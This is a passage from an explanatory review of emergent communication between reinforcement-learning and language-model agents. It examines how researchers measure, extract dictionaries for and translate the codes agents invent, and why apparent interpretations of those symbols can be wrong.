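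Separately trained PPO agents can do much better than this. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a 5×5 grid with two items of different value. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same moment. At every step, each could send the other one of four symbols. They succeeded more than 95% of the time when tested on item values that had not occurred in training. A simple statistical model trained on the messages could also recover facts such as an item's position better than chance. The percentages aren't comparable with Bhardwaj's, because the game was different and the agents could exchange messages throughout a round. But these agents solved a harder coordination problem with the same learning algorithm, which suggests that DIAT's two-region code is not the best code such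 agents can develop.

### What this means for trust

Bhardwaj measured survivors saved, reward and steps taken, none of which measures trust. The experiment had no human users, so it can't show whether a readable code builds trust, let alone whether that trust would be warranted.

The experiment does show that two separate transformers, trained only by a shared reward, can develop short strings of discrete symbols that a person can list in a table and try to interpret. Bhardwaj concludes that the language is "effective and human-understandable". "Effective" fits the small naming games and the grid without an obstacle, but not the largest naming game or the grid with an obstacle. "Human-understandable" is fair if it means that Bhardwaj could propose a meaning for each word. This is some evidence for the first of the five premises, that people can read the messages, in one game with twelve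 objects. The second premise, that the reading is correct, is still open, and "ee" is a good reason to check it.

The grid code is the easiest of Bhardwaj's codes to understand because it contains so little information. An operator who read it correctly would learn that the observer can only tell the rescuer which of two regions to search. That would be worth knowing before sending the rescuer out, and would probably make the operator trust the pair less.

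## What it means for people to be able to read a learned language

Bhardwaj called DIAT's language "human-understandable" on the strength of a table that pairs words with meanings. Other researchers use this phrase, or "interpretable", for quite different achievements. The first premise of the argument for trust, that people can read the messages, could therefore mean any of the following:

1. The messages consist of discrete symbols.
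2. A complete dictionary gives a meaning for every message the agents send.
3. The language is compositional, so parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning.
4. A person or a program can translate the messages into English.
5. People can learn the code and use it with the agents.

A language can meet any of the first four conditions without meeting the next one, even though the conditions can look like steps towards full understanding.

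In an experiment in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), agents developed their own code of discrete symbols. The researchers trained a classifier to work out an agent's situation from the symbols it sent. The classifier was right 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for a code that people had specified in advance. The symbols carried information, but a table giving one situation for each symbol would often have been wrong.

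A language can have a complete dictionary without having any compositional structure. An office telephone directory lists everyone's extension, but the digits don't help a caller guess a new employee's number. Similarly, if a sender gives each object an arbitrary number, someone with the full list can read every message on it but can't tell what a new number means.

Suppose instead that the first symbol of each message marks how coarse an image's texture is and the second marks how its edges are arranged, in categories that English has no words for. This code is compositional, but a translator would struggle with it. Omoto and Taniguchi (2026) point out in *EmCom-Diffusion* that a symbol may consistently track a visual pattern that has no corresponding English noun.

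Finally, *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) presents a program that translates agents' messages into English phrases. Each message is a list of 64 continuous numbers, which nobody could compose by hand. The messages aren't discrete either, so a language can be translatable without meeting even the first condition on the list.

The kind of readability people need depends on what they want to do. The operator needs a dictionary or a translation to monitor the rescue robots, but has to be able to use the code to direct them by sending K or L. Discrete symbols alone aren't enough for either task. They make it possible to compile a dictionary, but someone still has to compile it.

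### Measuring compositional structure

The usual measure of compositional structure is topographic similarity, or TopSim. It assumes that in a compositional language, objects with similar meanings have similar messages. For every pair of objects, researchers record two distances: how much the objects differ and how much their messages differ. TopSim is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. It compares rankings, so it is 1 if both lists rank the pairs in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if the orders tend to be opposite.

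As an example, two codes each assign a two-letter message to four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In that order, the first code assigns aa, ab, ba and bb, and the second assigns aa, bb, ab and ba. The distance between two objects is the number of features that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of positions where the letters differ.

| Pair | Features that differ | Letters that differ, aa-ab-ba-bb code | Letters that differ, aa-bb-ab-ba code |
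|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The aa-ab-ba-bb code matches the features exactly, so its TopSim is 1. For the other code, the average of each column is 4/3. Multiplying the two deviations from the average for each pair and adding up the results gives −2/3, while the squared deviations add up to 4/3 in each column. The correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. (Using ranks gives the same answer here because each column contains only two different values.)

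Both codes win every game, since no two objects share a message. The same is true of all 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. Eight of them score 1 and the other sixteen score −0.5, so agents that picked one at random would score 1 a third of the time. The odds get much worse as the number of objects grows. With 64 objects (three features, each with four possible values) and messages of three symbols from an alphabet of four, only 82,944 of the roughly 10⁸⁹ winning codes give each feature its own position in the message. Neural networks don't choose codes at random, but the reward doesn't favor one winning code over another.

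However, a code can have structure and still get a low score. The code that scored −0.5 has a simple rule: the first letter gives the shape, a for square and b for circle, and the two letters match if the object is red and differ if it is blue. A person could learn this in a minute. The code scores low on TopSim because changing only the shape changes both letters. Omoto and Taniguchi point out more generally that a code could preserve all the information about the images and still score close to zero if it gave each image its own message but gave similar images unrelated messages.

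A higher TopSim score also doesn't mean that a dictionary would be unambiguous. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents invent codes for eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. In each of 200 rounds, the receiver saw one of 27 possible messages and chose among four objects. Some pairs could consult a shared table of which messages had worked. They were right 83% of the time in the last 50 rounds, but their average TopSim was almost exactly zero because they had in effect memorized a list. Pairs that could see only their last 20 rounds had the highest average TopSim, 0.35, but were right only 66% of the time, and on average three-quarters of their objects had the same most common message as another object.

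Each kind had only three runs, and TopSim varied a lot between runs, so the ranking might not hold in a larger experiment. Whatever the ranking, the shared messages are a problem for a reader. The receivers could often work out which object was meant because they had only four to choose from, but someone who saw the message without those four objects could not.

### What happened when agents had room to choose

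By 2017, several groups had reported that agents trained by reward invented languages that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, looked for the conditions under which this happens. Their world had 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, couldn't see it but had to name two of its features, such as its colour and shape. The answerer didn't know which two. Each agent spoke twice, one symbol at a time, starting with the questioner.

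Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. They tried three designs:

| Symbols available (questioner / answerer) | Answerer's memory | Games won, familiar objects | Games won, unseen objects | At least one feature right, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Kept | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 / 12 | Kept | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 / 4 | Erased after each turn | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

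When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, sometimes more than one pair. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle. As with the telephone directory, each entry had to be learned separately. The agents had never agreed on pairs for unseen objects, so they usually failed on them.

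In the design with 3 and 12 symbols, the questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two features it needed, and its second symbol followed no consistent pattern. The answerer used its two symbols together to identify one of the 16 possible combinations of values. Its second symbol had no meaning apart from the first, and the same symbol stood for different things in different tasks. The agents therefore had no compositional code, although the design seems to invite one because there are three kinds of feature and twelve possible values. Someone could still compile a complete dictionary of the code, but its entries would have to be pairs of symbols.

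A compositional code appeared only when Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between turns. The answerer could no longer tell the first turn from the second, so a symbol couldn't mean different things in each. The questioner used X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. In reply to X, 1 meant blue and 4 meant red, while in reply to Y, 1 meant triangle and 2 meant square. Kottur and colleagues made both changes together, so their results don't show whether the smaller vocabulary alone would have been enough.

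A person can learn this code from a table of three questions and twelve answers, and use it to predict a conversation about an object the agents have never seen. The prediction will sometimes be wrong. The agents lost about a quarter of games with unseen objects, mostly because the answerer gave the wrong answer to the right question. In such a game, the table might lead a reader to expect 4 for a red object, but the agent would send something else.

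The test was small. The percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 wins out of 78 games, the total that 13 unseen objects and six tasks would give. But the improvement from 20 wins to 58 is far too large to be explained by luck in the test games. All three designs also beat random guessing, which would get both features right one time in 16.

These agents were small networks that started with no language. The language models that Talebirad and colleagues studied nine years later had already learned the words "red" and "circle", but they too usually settled on lists of whole messages. In the clearest exception, the sender assigned A to red, B to small, C to blue, D to circle and E to square in its private notes. The receiver never adopted this scheme and instead kept a list of whole messages, but it was still right 88% of the time.

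### Extracting a dictionary

Kottur and colleagues could work out their agents' code by inspecting a few conversations. Larger codes call for an automatic method, and one approach is to measure which symbols occur together with which meanings. Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *Speaking Your Language*, did this with normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. If p(x) is how often a symbol occurs, p(y) how often a meaning occurs, and p(x, y) how often they occur together, then

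NPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log p(x, y).

Suppose a symbol appears in 10% of messages and the number 18 appears in 10% of the scenes they describe. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide 1% of the time, and the NPMI will be 0. If they always occur together, the NPMI will be 1. If they coincide 8% of the time, it will be about 0.82, and the symbol probably relates to 18. Lipinski and colleagues added a symbol and its matching meaning to the dictionary when their NPMI passed a threshold, usually 0.5. They also applied the method to whole messages and pairs of neighbouring symbols, since any of these might carry a meaning.

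In the game the agents played, the receiver saw a long sequence of different numbers. The sender saw only five neighbouring places in that sequence, with the target number hidden, and had to tell the receiver which number was missing. It could do so by referring to a neighbour, as in "two to the right of 18". Each message had three symbols from an alphabet of 26. After training, all 16 pairs of agents succeeded more than 98% of the time.

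According to the dictionary, one pair used an opening 7 to mean "two to the right of" and the symbols 0 and 2 to mean 18, so the message 7-0-2 identified the number two places after 18. (The paper's printed extract from the dictionary gives 7 the opposite direction, presumably by mistake, but a reader would have to try the message on the receiver to be sure.) Other messages could not be divided into meaningful parts. For instance, the same pair used 11-11-11 when the target was the first number in the sequence.

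This study is distinctive because Lipinski and colleagues tested the dictionary on the receiver. They composed messages from its entries, created scenes that the messages should describe, and measured how often the receiver picked the right number. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Messages composed from | Average accuracy | Best pair of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for targets near the ends of the sequence | 90% | 94% |
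| Whole messages for a particular neighbour in a particular place | 36% | 37% |
| The part for the neighbour only, with the position left out | 22% | 28% |
| The parts for the neighbour and the position together | 30% | 78% |

The first result is excellent, but messages of this kind made up only about 1% of the agents' messages. The results for everything else are much weaker. The most language-like entries, with separate parts for neighbour and position, worked very well for one pair of agents but averaged only 30%. The method found position parts in only a quarter of the pairs. Lipinski and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, so these figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

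The receivers understood the senders almost perfectly, so most of what the agents knew about their language was missing from the dictionary. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that some symbols may depend on context. In English, people pilot a plane but not a car, and a learner who combined dictionary words at random would make many mistakes like "pilot a car". Parts of messages might also combine by rules more complicated than placing one after another. The code for coloured shapes that scored −0.5 has a rule of this kind. Neither of its letters occurs more often with red than with blue, so scoring each letter separately would identify the shape but not the colour.

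ASRD, the algorithm of Vanderplaetse and colleagues, looks for symbols that stay fixed within a group of messages, such as those about circles, instead of measuring frequencies. When several positions vary together from group to group, it treats them as a combination. It then discards any position that has the same symbol in every group, since that symbol can't distinguish one group from another, and keeps the remaining patterns as the rules.

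Vanderplaetse and colleagues used it on agents that described pictures of two shapes, such as a filled circle above and to the left of a cross. One set of agents sent ten-symbol messages in which seven symbols never changed and the other three partly described the shapes. For example, if the first of these three was 12, both shapes were hollow. Two filled shapes of different kinds always produced 10-10-10, which didn't show which was the square and which was the circle. No rule covered the shapes' relative positions.

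This is the sort of fault that people hope to find by reading messages. These agents identified the right picture only 24% of the time, which a language with no way to express position would help explain. But the messages may still have expressed position even though ASRD found no rule for it. ASRD would also find no rule for colour in the −0.5 code, because the messages for red objects, aa and bb, have no letter in common.

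The agents did far better on photographs of people, animals and round objects, with about 95% accuracy, but their TopSim was close to zero. For one sender, each rule that ASRD found tied a long combination of symbols to one value of one attribute. For instance, a string of 4s and 18s meant skateboarding, and no part of it meant anything by itself. Vanderplaetse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may work poorly on such languages. They report no test in which the receiver had to act on messages composed from the rules.

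Their analysis of the shapes left out rare messages, which would matter to anyone using the method for safety. They generated 100 images of each arrangement, and if a sender described the same arrangement in several ways, they kept only the messages that it used at least 15% of the time. This makes sense for describing normal usage, but someone monitoring the rescue robots might care most about the message that the sender uses once in a hundred times.

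A more recent method produces larger dictionaries. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) describes an algorithm that finds the strongest association between a string of symbols and a meaning, adds it to the dictionary, deletes it from the data, and repeats with what is left. Applied to English captions, it correctly linked the phrase "stop sign" to stop signs. In one emergent language, it found that 32 meant a circle and that 3 followed by 6 meant "not gray".

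The dictionaries for five emergent languages had between 156 and 1,124 entries. The largest came from a game about simple coloured shapes. In that language, the words for a single meaning varied about as much as a choice among eight equally common synonyms. A program could easily use such a dictionary, but a person would find it hard to use for talking to the agents. Boldt and Mortensen point out that nobody knows the true dictionary of an emergent language, so they could check the algorithm's accuracy only on human languages and artificial ones they had generated.

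All three methods require the researcher to supply the possible meanings. Lipinski and colleagues supplied numbers and positions, Vanderplaetse and colleagues supplied properties of images, and Boldt and Mortensen assume that someone has already broken each meaning into parts. If the agents communicate about something that nobody listed, it can't appear in the dictionary.

### Translating by matching beliefs

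Translation between human languages usually relies on parallel text, such as a speech in both English and German. No such text exists for an emergent language, so Andreas and colleagues used the game itself instead. They treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Suppose two cars that can't see each other are approaching a crossing, and one of them sends a message. Someone who knows how often that car sends each message in each situation can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each situation is, given the message:

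p(situation | message) ∝ p(message | situation) × p(situation).

The result is a list of probabilities, which Andreas and colleagues treat as the meaning of the message. They calculate the same kind of list for each phrase that human players used in the same game. The best translation is the phrase whose list is closest to the message's, on average, across the contexts in which the two might occur. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

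Andreas and colleagues could have translated messages by matching what listeners do, but they matched beliefs because they wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents. Their own example shows how matching actions might mislead people. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, while another has only "few", for shapes with few sides, and "many". A receiver has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape. The best description of a hexagon is "many", but only "few" guarantees the right lever in this game, so a translator that matched only actions would choose a false description.

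Matching beliefs also limits how much reward a listener can lose by relying on a translation. Andreas and colleagues proved, for a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, that if the divergence between beliefs is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in average reward. A divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2, but at 0.5 the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because rewards only range from 0 to 1.

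They tested the method on games with colours and birds and on a driving game, for which they recorded almost 400 games between human players. In one driving test, a statistical model of a human listener received a translated message and had to decide which of two situations the speaker was in. The model agreed with real people's judgements 77% of the time. It was right 57% of the time with translated messages, 77% with messages that people had written, and 50% with phrases chosen at random. With the phrase that people used most often in similar situations, it was right 45% of the time, perhaps because common phrases can be uninformative.

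In another test, the program translated in the other direction, from a human driver's messages to an agent's. The pairs completed 67% of their journeys when the program used belief matching and 64% when it chose translations at random. If Andreas and colleagues had reported only the 67%, readers might well have concluded that the two drivers understood each other.

### Translating without paired examples

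Andreas and colleagues needed records of people playing the same game, but Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, needed only the agents' messages and a separate set of English captions, with no messages matched to captions. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on both sets. In the main step, called back-translation, the model translates a message into English and back, and it is trained to recover the original message.

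A successful round trip alone wouldn't show that the English was right, because the model could swap meanings in one direction and swap them back in the other, as in Denamganaï's proof. Levy and colleagues therefore compared the translations with captions people wrote for the same photographs.

The messages came from referential games. A sender saw a photograph and sent six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver had to find the photograph among ten. The game had four versions, which differed in the nine wrong photographs. If the target was a giraffe, the wrong photographs were random, other giraffes, other animals, or from nine different non-giraffe categories, depending on the version.

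Levy and colleagues used two main kinds of score. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human caption. Each photograph had five captions, and they used the closest match. They also used CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how well each translation fitted the photograph.

| Wrong photographs | Games won | BLEU | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
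| Random | 80% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Same category as the target | 71% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Nine other categories | 78% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 14% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

BLEU scores below 10 are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 translating Chinese captions into English, using a smaller collection of text. The translations often got the general subject right but the details wrong. For example, a dog on a bed with a stuffed animal became a child on a bed with a stuffed animal, and a red and white bus became a blue and white one. These examples come from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, so a typical translation was presumably worse.

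The agents were most successful with random photographs, but the messages from the game with nine other categories were the easiest to translate. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game encouraged messages about the object's category, which captions also tend to mention. They also found that languages whose individual symbols were more closely tied to single attributes tended to have lower translation scores. If this holds more widely, making a language more compositional could make it harder to translate.

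The system translated languages from separate training runs of the same game, and the photographs on which it did well or badly differed from run to run. A translator therefore has to learn each pair's language afresh, and an operator who retrained the rescue robots couldn't assume that the old translation still applied.

### What a fluent translation shows

Levy and colleagues trained their translator to produce English captions, so its output should tend to read like a caption whatever the message contains. One sender described a man on a skateboard by sending the same symbol six times, and the translation was "A man riding a skateboard down a street." The message may have conveyed the man and the skateboard, but the human caption mentions a pavilion and no street. In another case, the translator correctly described a laptop on a table but added a mouse.

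To measure how much of a translation comes from the message, researchers need to know what the translator would produce without a meaningful one. Levy and colleagues tested this with messages from untrained agents, and the BLEU score fell almost to zero. The comparison shows that training gave the messages some structure that the translator could use. It is less helpful for measuring how much the messages convey, because the translator seems to have failed completely on the untrained agents' messages. None of the phrases in its output appeared in the English captions it had learned from. The more relevant baseline is the score of a fluent caption unrelated to the photograph, since a phrase as common as "a man in a" would match many human captions by chance.

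The CLIP scores have the same problem. They ranged from 0.176 to 0.191, compared with 0.151 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for captions written by people. The translations therefore covered 18% to 29% of the distance from meaningless messages to human captions. If fluent but irrelevant captions would score more than 0.151, the true share is smaller.

Omoto and Taniguchi dealt with this problem more directly by turning messages into pictures instead of sentences. They trained an image generator on pairs of photographs and messages, then had it reconstruct new photographs from the messages alone. Because image generators nearly always produce something plausible, Omoto and Taniguchi also trained the same generator on two kinds of messages that couldn't convey anything about a particular photograph. One was a random message for each photograph, and the other was the same message for every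 photograph.

By one measure of similarity, the pictures made from real messages scored 0.64 against the original photographs, while those made from random and constant messages both scored about 0.49. A measure based on a model trained only on images separated them much better, with scores of 0.25 for the real messages, 0.02 for random ones, 0.03 for constant ones and 0.44 for captions written by people. The comparison with random and constant messages gives some confidence that the real messages conveyed a good deal about the photographs.

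Omoto and Taniguchi also tested a translator trained on messages paired with captions. They translated a photograph's message and used the translation to choose which of two other photographs looked like the original. The choice was right 74% of the time when the two photographs' captions could differ fairly freely in how closely they matched the original's, but only 55% of the time when both matched about equally well. Guessing would give 50%. In the second case, using pictures reconstructed from the same messages gave the right choice 63% of the time. Some decline was inevitable, since they judged the translations by comparing them with captions. But the messages evidently contained visual information that the English left out, and a reader who had only the translation would not know it was there.

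Researchers could check any translator by shuffling the messages so that each is paired with the wrong scene, then scoring each translation against that scene. Suppose 90% of the cells that the rescue robots approach are clear, and a translator produces "the cell ahead is clear" for every message. It will be right 90% of the time both before and after the shuffle, so the operator will know that its translations don't depend on the messages.

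## Whether the symbols mean what the reader thinks

A table of symbols can be complete and easy to learn and still give the wrong meanings. The second premise, that the reader interprets the symbols correctly, is hard to establish because any record of how agents have used them is finite, and several interpretations will usually fit it.

Suppose a sender has described 200 objects to a receiver. It sent the symbol g for every square and for nothing else. All the squares happened to be red, but so were some of the circles, so g can't just mean "red". One reader writes down "red square" and another writes "square". Both readings fit all 200 messages. The readers disagree only about whether the sender would use g for a blue square, which it has never seen.

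A symbol's use in training fits many more readings than the ones that occur to people. In the experiment by Kottur and colleagues, 13 of the 64 objects never appeared in training. A sender might or might not use a given symbol for each of those 13, so 2¹³, or 8,192, patterns of use are consistent with how it used the symbol for the other 51. Most of these patterns sound absurd in English, such as "red squares, plus dotted green triangles". People largely agree on which groupings are natural, so they dismiss such patterns without noticing. A network trained only by reward may group things differently.

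Winning a referential game doesn't show what the agents' messages mean, because the target is nearly always a single object with both a colour and a shape. Denamganaï argues that such a game can never test whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". That is a little too strong, since a researcher who compares many rounds may notice agents sending the same message for blue squares, but the score won't show the difference. A game with several targets at once can test this, because if the targets are a blue circle, a blue square and a blue triangle, a message that means "blue circle" will fail. *CtD* (2026) reports that using several targets was crucial for getting agents to extract concepts such as "red" and "triangle" from images, and that researchers seldom use such games.

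### Success on pure noise

The best-known example of a plausible reading that failed comes from the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which the agents' symbols matched human categories better than chance. The researchers also tried a harder version, in which the sender and the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. For example, each might see a different beaver. The agents could no longer rely on details of a particular picture, so their symbols seemed more likely to stand for kinds of object.

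Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions with the same 463 kinds of object and trained 100 pairs of agents on each. They then compared how the agents represented photographs internally. Each agent turns a photograph into a list of numbers, but nobody can compare two networks' lists directly, because the first number in one has no particular connection to the first number in the other. They therefore used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each network, they calculated how similar its representations were for every pair of photographs in a new set of 4,610. They then correlated the two networks' similarities, as in TopSim but with a second network in place of the messages.

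They compared the agents with each other and with their input, which came from a network trained to classify photographs and so already tended to place objects of the same kind close together. They expected the sender, the receiver and the input to converge. In the 96 runs where agents learned to communicate about identical photographs, agreement between the sender and receiver was 0.98, but each agent's agreement with the input was only 0.33. In the four runs that failed, agreement between the agents was 0.39, and they stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Learning to communicate apparently moved the agents away from a description of the photographs that people would recognise.

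Photographs of the same kind of object became less alike inside the sender, and their average similarity on a standardised scale fell from 1.94 to 0.57. Two avocados went from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against a harmless explanation for the lower correlation with the input, which is that the agents merged all dogs into one because they never had to tell one dog from another. They would then still have had a symbol that meant "dog", but photographs of dogs should have become more alike.

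Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the agents on random noise in place of photographs. The table gives the percentage of reward earned by the best pair from each version, where guessing would earn 50%:

| | Tested on identical photographs | Tested on different photographs of the same kinds | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on identical photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Trained on different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

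The agents trained on different photographs did slightly better on noise than on the game they had trained for.

Suppose a reader concludes that symbol 12 means "dog" because the sender mostly used it when the target was a dog. With that meaning, the symbol would be useless for distinguishing two patterns of noise, since neither contains a dog. Yet the agents could still use their symbols to pick out the right pattern, which casts doubt on the reader's interpretation. Bouchacourt and Baroni also switched the target in 1,000 pairs of noise patterns. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs, so the symbols seem to express a comparison between the two inputs, not a property of either one alone.

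A very simple code, such as one where 12 means "the target has more of some visual quantity than the other picture" and 30 means "it has less", would behave like this. If photographs of dogs tend to have a lot of this quantity, the sender will use 12 for most dogs, and 12 will seem to mean "dog". But when the other photograph has even more of it, the sender will use 30 for the dog. The code works just as well on noise, because two patterns of noise will almost always differ in the quantity too.

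The noise test is limited because networks can behave strangely on inputs unlike anything in their training. Success on noise shows that the agents could manage without objects, but they may still have used the objects in photographs. The avocado and telephone results largely remove this concern because they came from photographs.

### Why winning allows arbitrary meanings

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, gave a mathematical explanation. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs chosen at random. They proved, under mild assumptions, that every optimal code is semantically consistent in a reconstruction game, where the receiver must reproduce the input from the message alone, but that an optimal code need not be when the receiver only picks the target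 from several candidates.

For example, a sender might have only two messages, A and B, for four equally common photographs, two of dogs and two of trucks. It could use A for both dogs and B for both trucks, or A for one dog and one truck and B for the other two. The receiver has to choose between the target and one distractor, drawn at random from the same four photographs. Under either code, the distractor has the same message as the target half the time, and the receiver then has to guess, so it wins 75% of rounds.

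Ben Zion and colleagues showed that, with one distractor, the best code minimizes the sum of the squared frequencies of the messages. Here that sum is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 for both codes. The sum does not depend on what the photographs show, so training to minimize it does not favor the code that groups dogs with dogs. In the reconstruction game, the mixed code would do badly, because the best response to A would be something halfway between a dog and a truck.

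Ben Zion and colleagues also trained agents on pictures of single coloured shapes, and the agents that were better at finding a target picture had less meaningful messages. Agents trained to pick the target found it among 41 candidates 62% of the time, but the pictures that shared a message varied only 18% less than a random grouping would. Agents trained to reconstruct the picture found the target only 32% of the time, when the researchers counted the candidate closest to the reconstruction as the agents' choice, but the pictures that shared a message varied 48% less than a random grouping would.

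With handwritten digits, the reductions were 64% and 31%, and the reconstruction agents were also better at finding the target, so a high score doesn't always require less meaningful messages. The agents trained to pick the target didn't end up with completely arbitrary codes either, though the theory allows it. The comparison assumes that the distance between two pictures, calculated from their numerical values, reflects how much they differ in meaning. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every kind of data.

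### Attempts to make symbols stand for objects

If agents exploit details that people don't notice, one remedy is to make those details unreliable. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents on 1.3 million photographs. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, where guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. In some versions, the two agents saw different copies of each photograph, cropped, recoloured and blurred at random, so the pixel values no longer matched. The agents either shared a vision network or had separate ones.

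| | Games won, new photographs | Games won, noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copies, separate vision | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered copies, shared vision | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Altered copies, separate vision | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Altered copies, shared vision | 82.2% | 0.8% |

Altering the copies lowered the score on photographs and eliminated the success on noise. Anyone choosing among the four systems by score would have picked the second, the only one whose symbols had no statistically detectable relationship to the kinds of object in the photographs.

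The symbols that came from altered copies were easier to interpret, although they rarely matched English nouns. One seemed to stand for birds on branches, another for dogs indoors, and another for things that glow in the dark. Dessì and colleagues call the code "partially interpretable" and say researchers still need to find out whether partial interpretability is good enough for working with people.

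Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, tried a similar remedy on small photographs in ten classes, such as cars. They took the five photographs, out of 128, that the receiver ranked most likely to be the target and counted how many belonged to the target's class. A receiver that found the target and ranked the rest at random would average about 1.4. Agents that learned to see from scratch averaged 1.5, which suggests that their messages conveyed almost nothing about class. The average rose to 2.0 with independently altered copies of the photographs, and to 2.2 when the sender's network also had to work out how far its picture had been rotated. But the accuracy of the receiver's first choice fell from 94% to 72% and then to 53%.

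An average of 2.2 out of 5 is still low. Mihai and Hare also couldn't tell what else the messages contained. It might have been properties that people would recognise, such as colour, or a more robust fingerprint computed from the pixels.

Another approach is to give the agents the objects in advance. *Cognitively-Inspired Emergent Communication via Knowledge Graphs for Assisting the Visually Impaired* (2025) describes agents that receive each scene as a graph of objects instead of raw pixels. This should discourage codes based on colour or texture, but some of the structure people then read in the messages is structure the designers put into the input.

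A reading can be wrong even if the agents pass the noise test. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023) built agents from existing vision networks and let them exchange messages of 64 numbers. None did better than chance on noise. To interpret the messages, Mahaut and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each message as a combination of a few of 1,024 features. For one feature, the images with the closest messages all showed black dogs on white backgrounds. The dogs were of different breeds and one was a drawing, so "black dog on a white background" seemed a safe reading.

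The researchers then applied the same feature to a collection of photographs of places. The closest messages belonged to pictures with something dark, such as people in black clothing or killer whales, in front of snow, tablecloths or pale floors. None showed a dog. Mahaut and colleagues suggest that such features may combine simpler properties, like the colours of the foreground and background. As with the red square, a reader could not tell from the photographs used to interpret the feature whether it meant "black dog" or "dark thing", because the dark things on pale backgrounds in those photographs were dogs.

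Symbols that already mean something to people can also mislead them. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) studied visual symbols used with current models that process both images and text. In a small exploratory test, seven people judged which concept, such as recursion or iteration, a symbol would steer a model towards. They were right about 36% of the time for the symbols with the strongest measured effects, and about 67% of the time for symbols that one model had chosen to steer another. The models seem to have followed human conventions when choosing symbols, even though those conventions were a poor guide to what affected the models most.

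### Successful misunderstandings

Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents at least agreed with each other, but Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings* that agents can win every round without agreeing.

Their game resembles the smallest signalling game, but the agents play it from separate rooms and share only the signal and the reward. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the receiver, which opens or closes a switch. Both get a reward of 1 if the action suits the light and −1 if it doesn't. Neither is told which action suits which light, and the sender never sees what the receiver did.

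The agents take turns sending and receiving, and they learn much like the urn players. For each signal, an agent keeps a running total of the reward it has earned by sending that signal for each light, and a separate total for each action it has taken on receiving the signal. These totals can be used to check whether the sender's intent was met, meaning that the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal.

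Kondylidis and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with two agents. After 10,000 rounds, the average reward was 1.00, the maximum, but the agents met the sender's intent only 49% of the time. They met it almost always in about 40% of runs and almost never in another 40%. The researchers use the term "successful misunderstandings" for cases where the agents win without meeting the intent.

To see how this works, suppose that red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent X sends A for red and B for green, and agent Y sends B for red and A for green. On receiving A, Y opens the switch and X closes it. On receiving B, Y closes it and X opens it. There are four possible rounds:

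| Sender | Light | Signal | What the receiver does | Reward | What the sender would have done with that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Red | A | Y opens the switch | 1 | Close it |
| X | Green | B | Y closes the switch | 1 | Open it |
| Y | Red | B | X opens the switch | 1 | Close it |
| Y | Green | A | X closes the switch | 1 | Open it |

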